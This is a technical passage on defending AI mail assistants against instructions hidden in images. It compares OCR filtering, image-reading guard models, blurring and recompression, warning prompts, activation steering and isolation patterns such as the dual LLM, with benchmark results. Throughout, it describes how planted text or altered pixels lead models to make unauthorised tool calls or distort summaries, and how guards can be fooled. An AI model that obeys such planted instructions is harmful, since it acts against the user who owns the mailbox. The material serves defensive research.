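Recognition errors mostly affected whether the model reproduced the exact marker, not whether it attempted the requested operation. When the team corrected the errors within the planted passage, the share of responses with the exact marker in the right form rose by 14.44 percentage points. The share that attempted the operation rose by only 3.33 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A miscopied instruction can therefore still steer the model. A wrong character matters more to an attacker who needs an exact email address than to one who only wants to distort a summary.

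Chen and colleagues found that adding a transcript made their attacks less successful, which looks like the opposite result. They used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question from the user, and planted instructions to call a tool that the question did not require. An attack counted as successful only if the model called that tool with exactly the right arguments. In the tests with OCR, GPT-5-mini transcribed the image, and the assistant's model received both the transcript and the original image.

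The table shows the rate of unauthorised tool calls. The second row uses no OCR and serves as a comparison, because two of the OCR defences also included a warning.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image alone | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| The image, with a system prompt to treat its text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| The image and a transcript with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
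| The same, with a warning not to follow instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| The image and a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing the injection from the transcript helped less than leaving it in and marking the transcript as untrusted. The image still contained the instruction, and the cleaned transcript gave the model no reason to distrust the image, while the full transcript repeated the instruction between two reminders not to follow it. Chen and colleagues do not test whether this explains the difference, but the effect of the added warning is consistent with it. The warning reduced the rate from 19% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 16% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

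Much of the improvement may come from the warnings rather than from OCR. On Claude and Gemini, the system prompt alone stopped most of the attacks that had been succeeding. The marked transcript did better than the system prompt on all three models, by 5 to 15 percentage points, but its warning was worded differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the transcript. With 100 tasks per model, small differences such as 3% against 6% mean little.

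The results also favour the defences in two ways. Chen and colleagues developed the attack images against models without any of these defences and did not adapt them afterwards. An adaptive attacker would search for wording that works despite the transcript and the warning. The undefended rates also match those from the original search, which stopped as soon as an attempt on a task succeeded. The same images might have worked less often on a second try even without a defence, in which case part of each drop is not due to OCR.

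The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested whether a small open model would make harmless changes to an answer, while Chen and colleagues tested whether leading commercial models would make exact tool calls. Liu's fixed wordings almost never worked as images, so a transcript could hardly lower their success rate. Chen's images came from a long automated search and worked in about half of cases or more, so a transcript could lower their success rate much further. Liu's experiment also replaced the image with the transcript, while Chen's gave the model both.

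Marking the text as untrusted does not by itself explain the difference. Liu's system prompt also included an instruction to distrust the document, and Qwen3-VL-8B still followed 41.80% of the instructions in the transcripts. Larger models may follow such warnings more reliably, or the reminders may work better immediately before and after the text. Neither study tested these possibilities.

A mail system should therefore send the transcript to the filter but should not assume that the transcript is safe to give to the model. If the filter finds nothing, the model can receive the picture without the transcript. This avoids converting a missed instruction into text, since models tend to follow instructions more often in that form. The picture may still be unsafe, as Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its whole answer in 78% of cases when a page image contained an instruction to do so.

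Some assistants need the transcript anyway, because their model cannot process images or because a search index stores the words from scanned attachments. Search is easy to overlook because a scanned letter may arrive in March and only reach the model as plain text in June, when the user asks about an old invoice. The filter should check the transcript before it enters the index, and the assistant should label the text as untrusted whenever it retrieves it. The developer should also test planted instructions in transcript form on the model the product uses, since the two studies give no reason to expect the same result from every model.

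### Time, money and privacy

OCR is cheap enough to run on all incoming mail at most companies. Microsoft charges $1.00 per 1,000 images for its Purview scan and counts each page of a PDF as an image. If 1,000 employees each receive 20 pictures or scanned pages a day, their company would scan 5 million images in a year of 250 working days, for $5,000 or $5 per employee. The cost would be lower in practice, because Microsoft charges only once in five days for small images that recur across a customer's mail, such as logos and signatures. The price does not include a filter for injected instructions.

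The settings matter more than the price. Once an administrator turns on OCR for Exchange, Purview scans incoming, internal and outgoing mail by default. An administrator can restrict the scan to outgoing mail, which is a sensible way to save money if the company only wants to stop leaks. But the company would then be paying for OCR that misses any instructions in images sent by outsiders.

Good figures on delay are scarcer. Sywulak, in *OCR in Outbound DLP Scans*, warns customers of the mail-security company INKY that OCR may slow the delivery of outgoing mail and advises them to test it at low volume first, but gives no times. A mail assistant need not delay delivery, because the message can appear in the inbox at once while the assistant waits for the scan. The wait hardly matters for overnight sorting, but a user who opened a new message and immediately asked for a summary would notice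 it.

Request limits can cause longer delays. Model Armor accepts one picture per request, and Google Cloud sets a default quota of 1,200 requests a minute for each project, which customers can ask to raise. At the default rate, a backlog of 100,000 pictures would take about 83 minutes. Requests beyond the quota return an error, and an application that responds by skipping the check would let pictures through unchecked when traffic is heaviest.

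OCR also creates a privacy risk that is hard to quantify. People send pictures of passports, medical letters and bank cards, and OCR turns them into text that is easy to search and copy. The system can delete this text as soon as the filter has checked it, unless a search index needs it. Google Cloud states that Model Armor processes content in memory and discards it after the analysis, unless the customer turns on logging, in which case the logs may contain extracts.

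Google Cloud recommends starting in a mode that records detections without blocking anything, so that the customer can measure false alarms. That mode is useful only with logging turned on, so a company would store the most private text while it is still learning how often the filter is wrong. The company can limit the exposure by running the trial on volunteers' mail, restricting access to the logs and deleting them on a fixed date.

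## Guard models that inspect the image

OCR cannot detect a picture like the doctored DJI advertisement, which contained no legible instruction. A guard model that takes the image as input could in principle detect both such pictures and written instructions. Researchers have built most of these guards for web agents, which operate websites for a user and often work from screenshots, so the detection rates in this section come from web pages, not mail.

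### A classifier on image features

The simplest guard uses an image encoder to turn the picture into a vector *v*, and a small classifier to turn the vector into a probability that the picture is malicious:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *v* + *b*))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled pictures. The guard flags a picture when *p* exceeds a threshold the developer chooses.

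*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on a benchmark first released in October 2025. It contains 2,022 malicious images from six earlier attack studies and 948 harmless ones, most of them screenshots. The classifier used CLIP, a common image encoder, and was trained on 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 malicious images unrelated to web agents. It caught 2.9% of the malicious images and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones.

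The classifier probably did so badly because the vector describes the picture as a whole, and adding one line for AI assistants to a sailing poster barely changes its overall appearance. Training on web attacks improved detection of the attack in the training data, and sometimes of others, but raised false alarms to as much as 20% of harmless screenshots.

### Visual cues and extracted text

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, combine a simple measurement of the image with OCR. Their detector, released in April 2026, works in four steps:

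1. It converts the screenshot to greyscale and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. If *g* is the size of that change, the visual score is the variance of *g*, or mean(*g*²) − mean(*g*)². Attacked pages tended to score low, meaning that they were unusually uniform. The team set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless images would fall below it.
2. It runs OCR on the original and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which brings out faint writing.
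3. It searches the combined text for four kinds of cue: prompts to interact, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override instructions.
4. It combines the visual and textual results into one verdict.

Both the visual score and the text patterns contribute to detection. Without the visual score, detection fell from 66% to 49%. When the team replaced the text patterns with a general-purpose language model, detection fell to 37% and false alarms rose from 9% to 18%.

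Neither of SnapGuard's two checks suits mail especially well. Company logos and notices on plain backgrounds are also visually uniform, and promotional pictures often contain invitations to follow a link. The team did not test SnapGuard on mail, where its false-alarm rate could be quite different.

### Detection rates, speed and missed attacks

Du and colleagues used the WAInjectBench data with slightly more malicious images, 2,185 in all. The table shows results from both teams. JailGuard makes several altered copies of a picture, has a VLM describe each one, and flags the picture if the descriptions differ too much. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, a small VLM, as a detector, but only prompted GPT-4o to say whether the image contained an injection.

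| Detector | Caught (WAInjectBench) | False alarms (WAInjectBench) | Caught (Du) | False alarms (Du) | Seconds per image (Du) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature classifier | 2.9% | 0.3% | 44% | 25% | 0.04 |
| JailGuard | 6.8% | 4.5% | 8% | 28% | 6.12 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 20.8% | 9.3% | 13% | 4% | 0.18 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 38.1% | 0.2% | 55% | 0% | 14.50 |
| SnapGuard | – | – | 66% | 9% | 1.81 |

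The two sets of averages are not directly comparable because Liu, Wang and colleagues weight every image equally, while Du and colleagues weight every type of attack equally. This accounts for much of the difference for GPT-4o, but it can't explain the jump for the feature classifier. A lower threshold might explain that jump, since false alarms rose along with detection.

SnapGuard is about eight times as fast as GPT-4o and needs no graphics processor. OCR takes almost 99% of its running time. Du and colleagues also rank it above GPT-4o on F1 (0.75 to 0.71), a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. That ranking would mislead a mail provider because SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of harmless individual images, while GPT-4o flagged almost none.

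In WAInjectBench, GPT-4o caught between 75% and 94% of screenshots in which attackers had added visible pop-ups, forms, comments or messages, but at most 3% of images with changes too slight for a person to notice. Cohen and colleagues made this second kind of change to the DJI picture. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably read visible writing better, but that does not help it detect attacks that contain no writing.

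SnapGuard caught more of these faint alterations. It caught 75% of altered product photographs when it received each one on its own, but only 13% when they appeared in screenshots of web pages. A mail system that uses this sort of detector should therefore check every picture in a message separately, even if its assistant works from a screenshot of the whole message.

Text detectors did worse on the same images. Du and colleagues extracted the words with OCR and gave them to five text detectors, the best of which caught 29% of the attacks. Some attacks had no words to extract, but text detectors also missed attacks that contained text. In WAInjectBench, text detectors missed nearly all the pop-ups even when given the exact text, whereas GPT-4o caught three-quarters of them from screenshots.

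Combining detectors does not solve the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues combined their five image detectors in two ways. Flagging an image when any detector flagged it caught 49.8% of attacks but also flagged 13.8% of harmless images. Requiring a majority removed the false alarms but caught only 1.2% of attacks.

### Why a guard needs the user's request

None of the detectors in the table receives the user's request. Suppose a supplier emails a scanned invoice with "forward this to accounts" printed across the top. If the recipient asks the assistant what the invoice is for and the assistant forwards it, the supplier has made it do something the recipient did not ask for. If the recipient instead writes "please get this invoice to whoever needs to pay it", forwarding it to accounts is what they want.

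The picture is the same in both cases. A guard that computes its verdict from the image *I* alone must give both recipients the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them however good its training. The correct verdict depends on the request *T* as well:

verdict = *G*(*T*, *I*)

A vision-language model (VLM) can act as this kind of guard. It receives the request and the image, finds any text in the image that calls for an action, and checks whether that action would divert the assistant from the request. A good guard also returns the flagged text and its location in the image.

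*AlignSentinel* (2026), a detector for text, similarly separates instructions that conflict with the task from those that agree with it, and both from text that contains no instruction. Training on all three categories gave better detection than training on two, malicious and harmless.

Giving a detector the user's request does not guarantee that it will use it well. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested text detectors on the results of agents' tool calls. On two benchmarks, two general-purpose language models that received the request caught 54% to 78% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. The best specialised classifier caught 82% and 100% without the request. Adding the request to one small classifier's input raised its false-alarm rate from 4.4% to 69.7% on customer-service data, but its developers had not documented that use and may never have trained it for it.

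Training a VLM for the comparison seems to work better. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained guards on the user's request, the page's text and a screenshot. Their larger, 8-billion-parameter model caught 98.4% of attacks on artificial pages similar to its training data and raised no false alarms on 500 harmless ones. It caught 90.2% of attacks that used pop-ups added to real websites, but the published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 8% of the harmless pages in that test. A low false alarm rate on familiar material is therefore a poor guide to the rate on new kinds of content.

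A mail assistant sometimes has no specific request to give the guard. When it sorts mail overnight, the guard has only the user's standing preferences, and a request as broad as "deal with my post" authorises almost anything. Even a perfect comparison with the user's request would not show whether an invoice is genuine, because a fraudulent invoice matches a request to forward invoices as well as an honest one does.

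### Whether the verdict rests on the right evidence

*Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, September 2026) examined whether VLMs make this comparison or merely react to suspicious-looking text. Lee and Choi started with 2,092 screenshots of real shopping, travel and entertainment sites and had a language model write up to five harmless requests for each. For every request, another model wrote three short texts in matching styles: one that conflicted with the request, one that agreed with it and one that was unrelated. The researchers added one of the three to the screenshot and recorded its exact position.

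The result is 9,954 pairs, each with a request and a screenshot. The added text conflicts with the request in 62% of the pairs, agrees with it in 24% and is unrelated in 14%. Only the conflicting texts count as attacks. Each model's prompt included an instruction to act as a guard and an explanation that ordinary website commands, such as an invitation to add something to a shopping cart, are not attacks in themselves.

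Lee and Choi used several measures, because a correct verdict can rest on the wrong part of the picture:

- *Recall* is the share of attacks that the model flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- *Average precision* measures how well the model ranks cases by suspicion. Each model scored every case from 0 to 100. Sorting the cases by score and calculating, at each attack, what share of the cases so far are attacks gives a series of values whose mean is the average precision. A random order gives about 0.62, because 62% of the cases are attacks.
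- *Evidence-aligned detection* is the share of all attacks that the model both flags and locates. The model draws a box around the offending text. The location counts as correct if the area shared by this box and the true box is at least 30% of the area that the two cover together.
- *Counterfactual consistency* is the share of caught attacks for which the model changes its verdict to harmless after the researchers remove the conflict. They did this either by changing the request or by changing the text in the picture.

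| Model | Average precision | Recall | False positives | Flagged and located | Reversed after new request | Reversed after new picture text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 73.4% | 11.0% | 64.0% | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 48.2% | 12.6% | 45.3% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 54.1% | 17.9% | 42.6% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 40.3% | 11.8% | 4.7% | 29.9% | 65.5% |
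| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 63.4% | 47.7% | 1.8% | 52.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 42.1% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout have almost the same average precision (0.752 and 0.751), but Qwen both flagged and located 42.6% of the attacks, while Llama did so for only 4.7%. Llama often gave the right verdict but marked an unrelated photograph or menu as the attack.

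The location matters if a mail system is meant to paint over the offending line and let the assistant read the rest of the picture. With Llama's boxes, the system would usually cover something harmless and leave the instruction in place. But Llama quoted the right words for 91% of the attacks it caught, so a developer could use OCR to find those words in the picture. Lee and Choi tried a similar repair, in which the model transcribes the contents of its own box and the system searches again if the transcript does not match the quotation. This raised the share of Llama's caught attacks with a correct location from 3.8% to 32.7% under a stricter 50% overlap rule.

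#### Changing the request or the picture

For the request test, Lee and Choi took the command that a model had quoted as evidence and wrote a new request endorsing exactly that command, so the correct verdict became "harmless". GPT-5.6-luna gave that verdict in 99.9% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 58.7%, although Qwen had correctly located 94% of the attacks it caught. A mail guard that behaved like Qwen would still object to "forward this to accounts" about four times in ten after the user had asked for that.

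This test used only text, so it measures the comparison separately from reading the picture, while the picture test covers both. For 6,168 pairs of images, the researchers kept the request and replaced the conflicting text with text that agreed with the request, in the same place and style. GPT-5.6-luna reversed its verdict in 79.8% of the cases it had caught, and Gemma-3-27B in only 22.9%. A guard that reacts to the appearance of a banner keeps flagging it when the words become harmless. Similar pairs are useful in an audit.

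Lee and Choi also split the task into smaller steps to find out where the models went wrong. The model first quoted suspicious text without seeing the request, then reduced the quotation to a single command, and finally judged whether carrying it out would depart from the request. On the request test, Llama-4-Scout improved from 29.9% to 91.2%, so its main weakness had been comparing the command with the request. Gemma-3-27B fell from 52.9% to 27.0%. It had quoted the right text in fewer than half of the attacks it caught, and the comparison cannot work if the quoted text is wrong.

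The split did not reliably help on the picture test, where false alarms rose for five of the six models. The models tended to treat any difference between a command and the request as a conflict, even when the command fit the request. That would be a nuisance in mail, where users rarely spell out every step they want.

The benchmark has limits besides its use of web pages. Models wrote the requests and the added texts, with little human checking of the labels. The researchers tested general-purpose VLMs rather than guards trained for the task. They also didn't test an adaptive attacker, so the recall figures are probably higher than they would be against one.

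### A guard can be fooled too

A VLM guard has to read the same untrusted picture as the assistant. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Making MLLMs Blind* that leading VLMs acting as content moderators often failed to read or misjudged harmful text that people could read in images. In mail, the greatest danger is text that the assistant can read but the guard cannot. This may happen if the guard is a smaller model or receives a smaller copy of the picture.

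The picture can also influence the guard's verdict. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this by inserting a fixed instruction to the guard in the code of malicious pages. Detection rose in seven of eight comparisons, apparently because the instruction made the pages look more suspicious, and fell by about 4 percentage points in the other. These results are only mildly reassuring because the experiment used no adaptive attacker and did not isolate instructions carried by pixels.

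The team also describes failures in which their guard detected the planted instruction, continued reasoning and then classified the page as harmless. Developers could store the guard's reasoning to look for such reversals, but this would add more private mail to the logs.

The guard should have no tools, and the surrounding software should accept only a verdict, a quotation and a position from it. A picture that takes control of the guard can then cause a missed attack or a false alarm, but cannot make it send mail. It also helps to choose a guard from a different model family than the mail assistant's, since a picture designed to deceive one model is less likely to deceive another that processes images differently.

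The time a guard model takes need not be an obstacle. WebAgentGuard took 2.15 or 3.24 seconds per step, depending on its size, while the web agents took between 5.4 and 7.7 seconds to choose an action. The guard ran at the same time as the agent, and the system held back the action until the guard returned its result. A mail assistant could likewise prepare a summary during the check and display it only afterwards.

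### False alarms in a million messages

Attacks make up most of the cases in these benchmarks and probably a tiny share of the pictures in real mail. This changes the meaning of an alarm. If *π* is the share of cases that are malicious, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 messages with images and 10 of them are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% without losing recall would still leave about 100 false alarms for the 9 correct ones.

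The rate of 10 in a million is an assumption, since nobody appears to have published a count for mail. Attacks can be far more common in other settings. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 CVs, or about 1%. The table applies the same 90% recall to a million cases in each setting.

| Setting | Malicious | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
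|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, as assumed | 0.001% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Mail, as assumed | 0.001% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| CVs | 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Lee and Choi's benchmark | 62% | 1% | 558,000 | 3,800 | 99.3% |

In the assumed mail, more than 99.9% of alarms would be false, even from a detector whose alarms are almost always right on the benchmark. The 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic, since GPT-5.6-luna, the best model in Lee and Choi's study, flagged 11% of the harmless cases. At that rate, it would produce about 110,000 false alarms in a million messages while catching seven of the ten attacks. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary mail might be lower, because the benchmark's harmless pictures all contain added text that resembles an attack.

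A detector can lose most of its recall when its threshold is set to keep false positives low enough for mail. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested text detectors on a collection in which 88.2% of the cases were attacks. With false positives held to 1%, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. Image guards may do better, but a recall figure is of little use to a mail provider without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

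Ordinary mail contains many images that can confuse a guard model. Shops send pictures with "click here" on a button, and banks send password-change warnings as images. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that fine-tuned text detectors gave near-certain injection scores to harmless passages that contained security vocabulary but no attempt to override instructions. A guard that looks for the same cues in images would probably flag the bank's warning.

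The form of the input also affects the false alarm rate. One detector in Liu's study flagged 1.2% of business emails presented as plain text, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. A mail assistant receives messages as tool results, with field names and other structure around them, so a developer should measure false alarms on messages in that exact form.

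Messages with several pictures give the guard several chances to be wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a message with *k* pictures is

1 − (1 − *F*)^*k*

If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless images and its errors are independent, a harmless newsletter with ten pictures has a 9.6% chance of triggering an alarm. Liu, Wang and colleagues make the same calculation for text on web pages, where a rate of 2.5% per passage became 15.5% per page. Logos and other pictures that recur in mail make errors less independent. They also let the system reuse its verdict on an identical file instead of checking it again, provided that the user's request has not changed in a way that could affect the verdict.

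The published benchmarks are too small to show whether a guard achieves a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless images, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 948 harmless images in WAInjectBench, that upper limit is about 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million messages with one image each. To support a claim of 0.01%, a provider would need to test about 30,000 harmless images without a false alarm.

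The harm from false alarms depends on how the system handles them. If analysts spent one minute on each of 10,000 alarms, they would need about 167 hours to find nine attacks. If the system instead withholds flagged images from the assistant, nobody has to review them, but 1% of the messages with images get a slightly poorer summary. A company might accept that for automatic summaries but find it a problem for an assistant that processes scanned invoices.

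## Limiting what an undetected instruction can do

If the sailing club's poster passes both the OCR filter and the guard model, the developer can still alter the picture before the mail assistant processes it, make the model less likely to follow the instruction in it, or restrict which of the model's requested actions the surrounding software will carry out.

### Degrading the picture

Chen and colleagues tested two simple ways of damaging the writing in an image, and two warning prompts. Recompression saves the picture as a low-quality JPEG, which discards fine detail. Blurring halves the resolution, then enlarges the picture to its original size. The table shows how often each model still made the unauthorised tool call.

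| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Recompression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving and restoring the resolution | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Prompt to treat writing in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt to make only the tool calls the user requests | 46% | 8% | 18% |

Blurring almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still complied in more than half of cases, which is consistent with its ability to read very small and faint type. As in the OCR tests, the team did not adapt the images to any of these defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably achieve higher success rates.

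Blurring tends to remove legitimate small print before it removes a planted instruction. Chen and colleagues report no figures for the harm to legitimate pictures, but a rough calculation shows the problem. On an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch, 8-point type is about 17 pixels high. Halving the resolution leaves about 8 pixels, roughly the size at which Balakrishnan and colleagues found that models begin to read reliably, and enlarging the page afterwards does not restore the lost detail. The payment terms on an invoice are often in 8-point type, whereas an attacker can choose a larger size.

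More thorough image cleaning can reduce performance more. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that adds noise to each picture and has an image generator reconstruct it. This stopped every attack in the main tests, but three of the four models kept only 67% to 69% of their usual performance on ordinary tasks. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages, because the reconstruction erased fine text.

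Those attacks used slight pixel changes, like those in the doctored DJI advertisement, and plain recompression can work well against them. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tuned pictures to take over an image-editing agent. Recompression lowered the success rate from 94.2% to 3.6%, and to 8.0% for pictures tuned to survive it. Moderate recompression is therefore an easy precaution against hidden changes, but it works poorly against legible writing.

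An image editor can also erase the planted words. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pictures with a block of planted text beside them. The success rate of attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 25.1% to zero, and the model answered questions about clean pictures almost as well as before, but the editing took about 13 seconds per picture. A white block beside a photograph is also easy to separate from it, whereas in a scanned letter the editor would first have to detect which sentences were planted.

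### Warning the model

The second prompt that Chen and colleagues tested forbids any tool call that the user's current message does not explicitly request. Like the prompt to treat writing in images as data, it helped a great deal on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it lowered the rate by only one percentage point on GPT-5.5.

The tool-call rule would also make a mail assistant less useful. An assistant that files messages overnight according to standing preferences has no current message from the user to authorise its actions.

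Warning a model about injected instructions can make it less accurate or more vulnerable to attack. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Qwen2-VL-7B, a general warning about injections lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 25.1% to 10.7%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers about clean pictures from 49.6% to 42.7%. A prompt to ignore instructions in the image raised the ASR to 31.5%. The team suspects that such prompts draw the model's attention to the planted text. Developers should test a warning on the model their product uses, with both clean pictures and attacks.

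Blurring worked best on GPT-5.5 and the warnings worked best on the other two models, so a developer might combine them. If their effects were independent, blurring plus the tool-call rule would reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to about 4% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues do not report results for this combination, and the images that get past one defence may be the ones most likely to get past the other.

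### Steering internal activations

Lu and colleagues' method, ARGUS, acts on a model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer while producing an answer. They gave models inputs with planted instructions, followed by either the correct answer to the user's question or the correct response to the planted instruction. They then trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell from the activations whether the model was following the user's question or the planted instruction. The classifiers for most layers were right nearly every time.

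Let *a* be an activation, *w* the classifier's weights and *b* its constant. The score *w* · *a* + *b* is positive when the model appears to be following the planted instruction. ARGUS lowers the score by shifting the activation:

*a*′ = *a* − *αw*, where *α* = max(0, (*w* · *a* + *b* + *τ*) / ‖*w*‖²)

*α* is the smallest shift along *w* that brings the score down to −*τ*, a typical value for answers that follow the user. If the score is already that low, *α* is zero and the activation stays the same. For the first token of an answer, ARGUS uses a fixed shift instead.

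Shifting too far made the answers worse, and so did shifting along some of the directions that stopped the attack. Because several directions separated the two behaviours well, the team could search for a combination that preserved correct answers. The finished system also has two classifiers. One in the early layers checks for a planted instruction, and one in the late layers replaces the answer with a refusal if the steering seems to have failed.

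On Qwen2-VL-7B, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate for images from 25.1% to 0.1% and added about 3 milliseconds per image. Accuracy on clean images did not change, and accuracy on attacked images rose from 30.9% to 46.3%. Without the final check, the attack success rate was 4.3%.

The steering starts only if the early classifier detects an instruction, so ARGUS is not a true fallback when detection fails. The classifier was almost perfect in these tests, but the planted text was always a plain block beside the picture, and every attack made the same kind of request. The tests also covered only one user instruction and one planted instruction at a time. They do not show what the steering would do when a user forwards a scanned form and asks the assistant to follow the form's instructions.

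### Testing whether an answer depends on the picture's anomalies

AVERT, released in November 2026, addresses pictures whose pixels push a model towards a chosen output without any legible instruction. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. The software compares the model's internal representation of the picture with averages from clean pictures and finds the few directions in which it deviates most.
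3. It recalculates how likely the answer would be without those directions. An answer that the attacker forced usually becomes much less likely.
4. It calculates how likely the same answer would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as a sum. A genuine answer becomes unlikely, but a forced one often does not.
5. If either result is suspicious, the model answers again with the unusual directions removed. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

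If the columns of *W* are the unusual directions, expressed as orthonormal vectors, the removal changes each image vector *v* to *v* − *WW*ᵀ*v* and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues tested AVERT on four open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. It cut the average attack success rate from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their usual performance. In development, the tests flagged about 5% of clean answers, and a false alarm led to a second answer instead of a refusal.

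An attacker who knew the method and tuned pictures to survive the removal succeeded in 23% to 26% of trials on Qwen2-VL. When the attacker also tried to evade the two tests, the success rate fell to between 0% and 15%, because the pictures lost most of their effect even on an undefended model. The team did not test legible writing like that on the club's poster.

Both ARGUS and AVERT need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a commercial model through an API cannot install either one and would depend on the vendor.

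### Why a model cannot ignore all writing in images

Any such defence faces a problem that Chang and colleagues call "trust boundary confusion". A picture can contain both guidance that an agent should take into account and instructions it should reject, and nothing in the pixels distinguishes the two. A system that accepts misleading text "fails open", and one that ignores useful text "fails closed".

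They tested this on agents that edit images or control robots. Some of the embedded writing was useful, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes, and some was misleading, such as a request for a different edit. An image-editing agent built on GPT-4o followed 55.9% of the useful writing and 7.8% of the misleading writing. With a filter that removed every embedded instruction, it followed neither kind.

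A mail assistant with such a filter might miss a reply deadline in a scanned letter or a change of venue on the club's poster. Even a request the assistant should not carry out may belong in the summary.

Chang and colleagues propose dividing the work among three model calls. The first transcribes all the text, the second compares it with the user's request and labels it helpful or misleading, and the third acts. Across seven ways of presenting the text, the GPT-4o agent followed at most 5.3% of the misleading text and at least 80.7% of the helpful text.

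This design would need changes for mail. When the judging model labels the writing helpful, the agent sets aside the user's request and follows only the picture. That makes sense for a sign marking a closed road, but in mail one wrong label would let a stranger overrule the user. Transcription also turns pictured instructions into typed ones, and Chang and colleagues accept that this leaves one type of attack as a threat. A safer mail assistant would report the writing to the user and let them decide what to do.

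Training a model to resist planted instructions can make it less likely to report them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the mail that the planted text requested, but SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the 4,300 injections, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

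### Keeping the reader away from the tools

Filters, warnings and training can all fail, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One of their case studies is a mail and calendar assistant with three example tasks: reporting the status of a project, telling regular collaborators about a holiday, and replying to a message with the information its sender wants.

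In the "dual LLM" pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted mail. A quarantined model reads the mail and has no tools. If the recipient asks the assistant to send a friend a summary of the newsletter, the privileged model has the quarantined one summarise the text and the poster. Ordinary software stores the summary under a label, and the privileged model passes this label to the mail tool without reading the summary. An instruction in the poster can still distort the summary the friend receives, but it cannot make the assistant forward a bank statement.

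The software has to keep everything the sender supplies away from the privileged model, including subject lines, file names and OCR transcripts. If the model's next step depends on a fact from the mail, the software can restrict the answer to a fixed form such as a date, a number, or yes or no. A planted instruction can still falsify an invoice amount, but it can't attach a command to that amount.

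### Fixing the plan before reading

With "plan-then-execute", a model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any mail. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send an email to the boss's address. An instruction in a calendar invitation cannot add a step or change the recipient, though it can change the text of the message.

This protection is much weaker when the user asks the assistant to reply with information a sender wants, because the plan must then include reading the message, searching the mailbox and replying. If the sender is an attacker, they need no other steps. A picture in the message can change what the assistant searches for, and the approved reply then delivers the result to the attacker.

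The table applies the paper's six patterns to mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend only the fixed plan, the program and the dual LLM for their mail assistant.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it costs a mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from predefined actions and never receives their results | Mail content cannot influence the model | Summaries and drafts based on mail |
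| Plan-then-execute | Mail cannot add actions to the plan | Tasks whose next step depends on a message |
| Map-reduce: a separate model call without tools reads each message and returns a restricted answer | One message cannot change how the assistant reads another | Tasks that combine free text from several messages |
| Dual LLM | No model with tools reads untrusted mail | Plans that adapt to the wording of a message |
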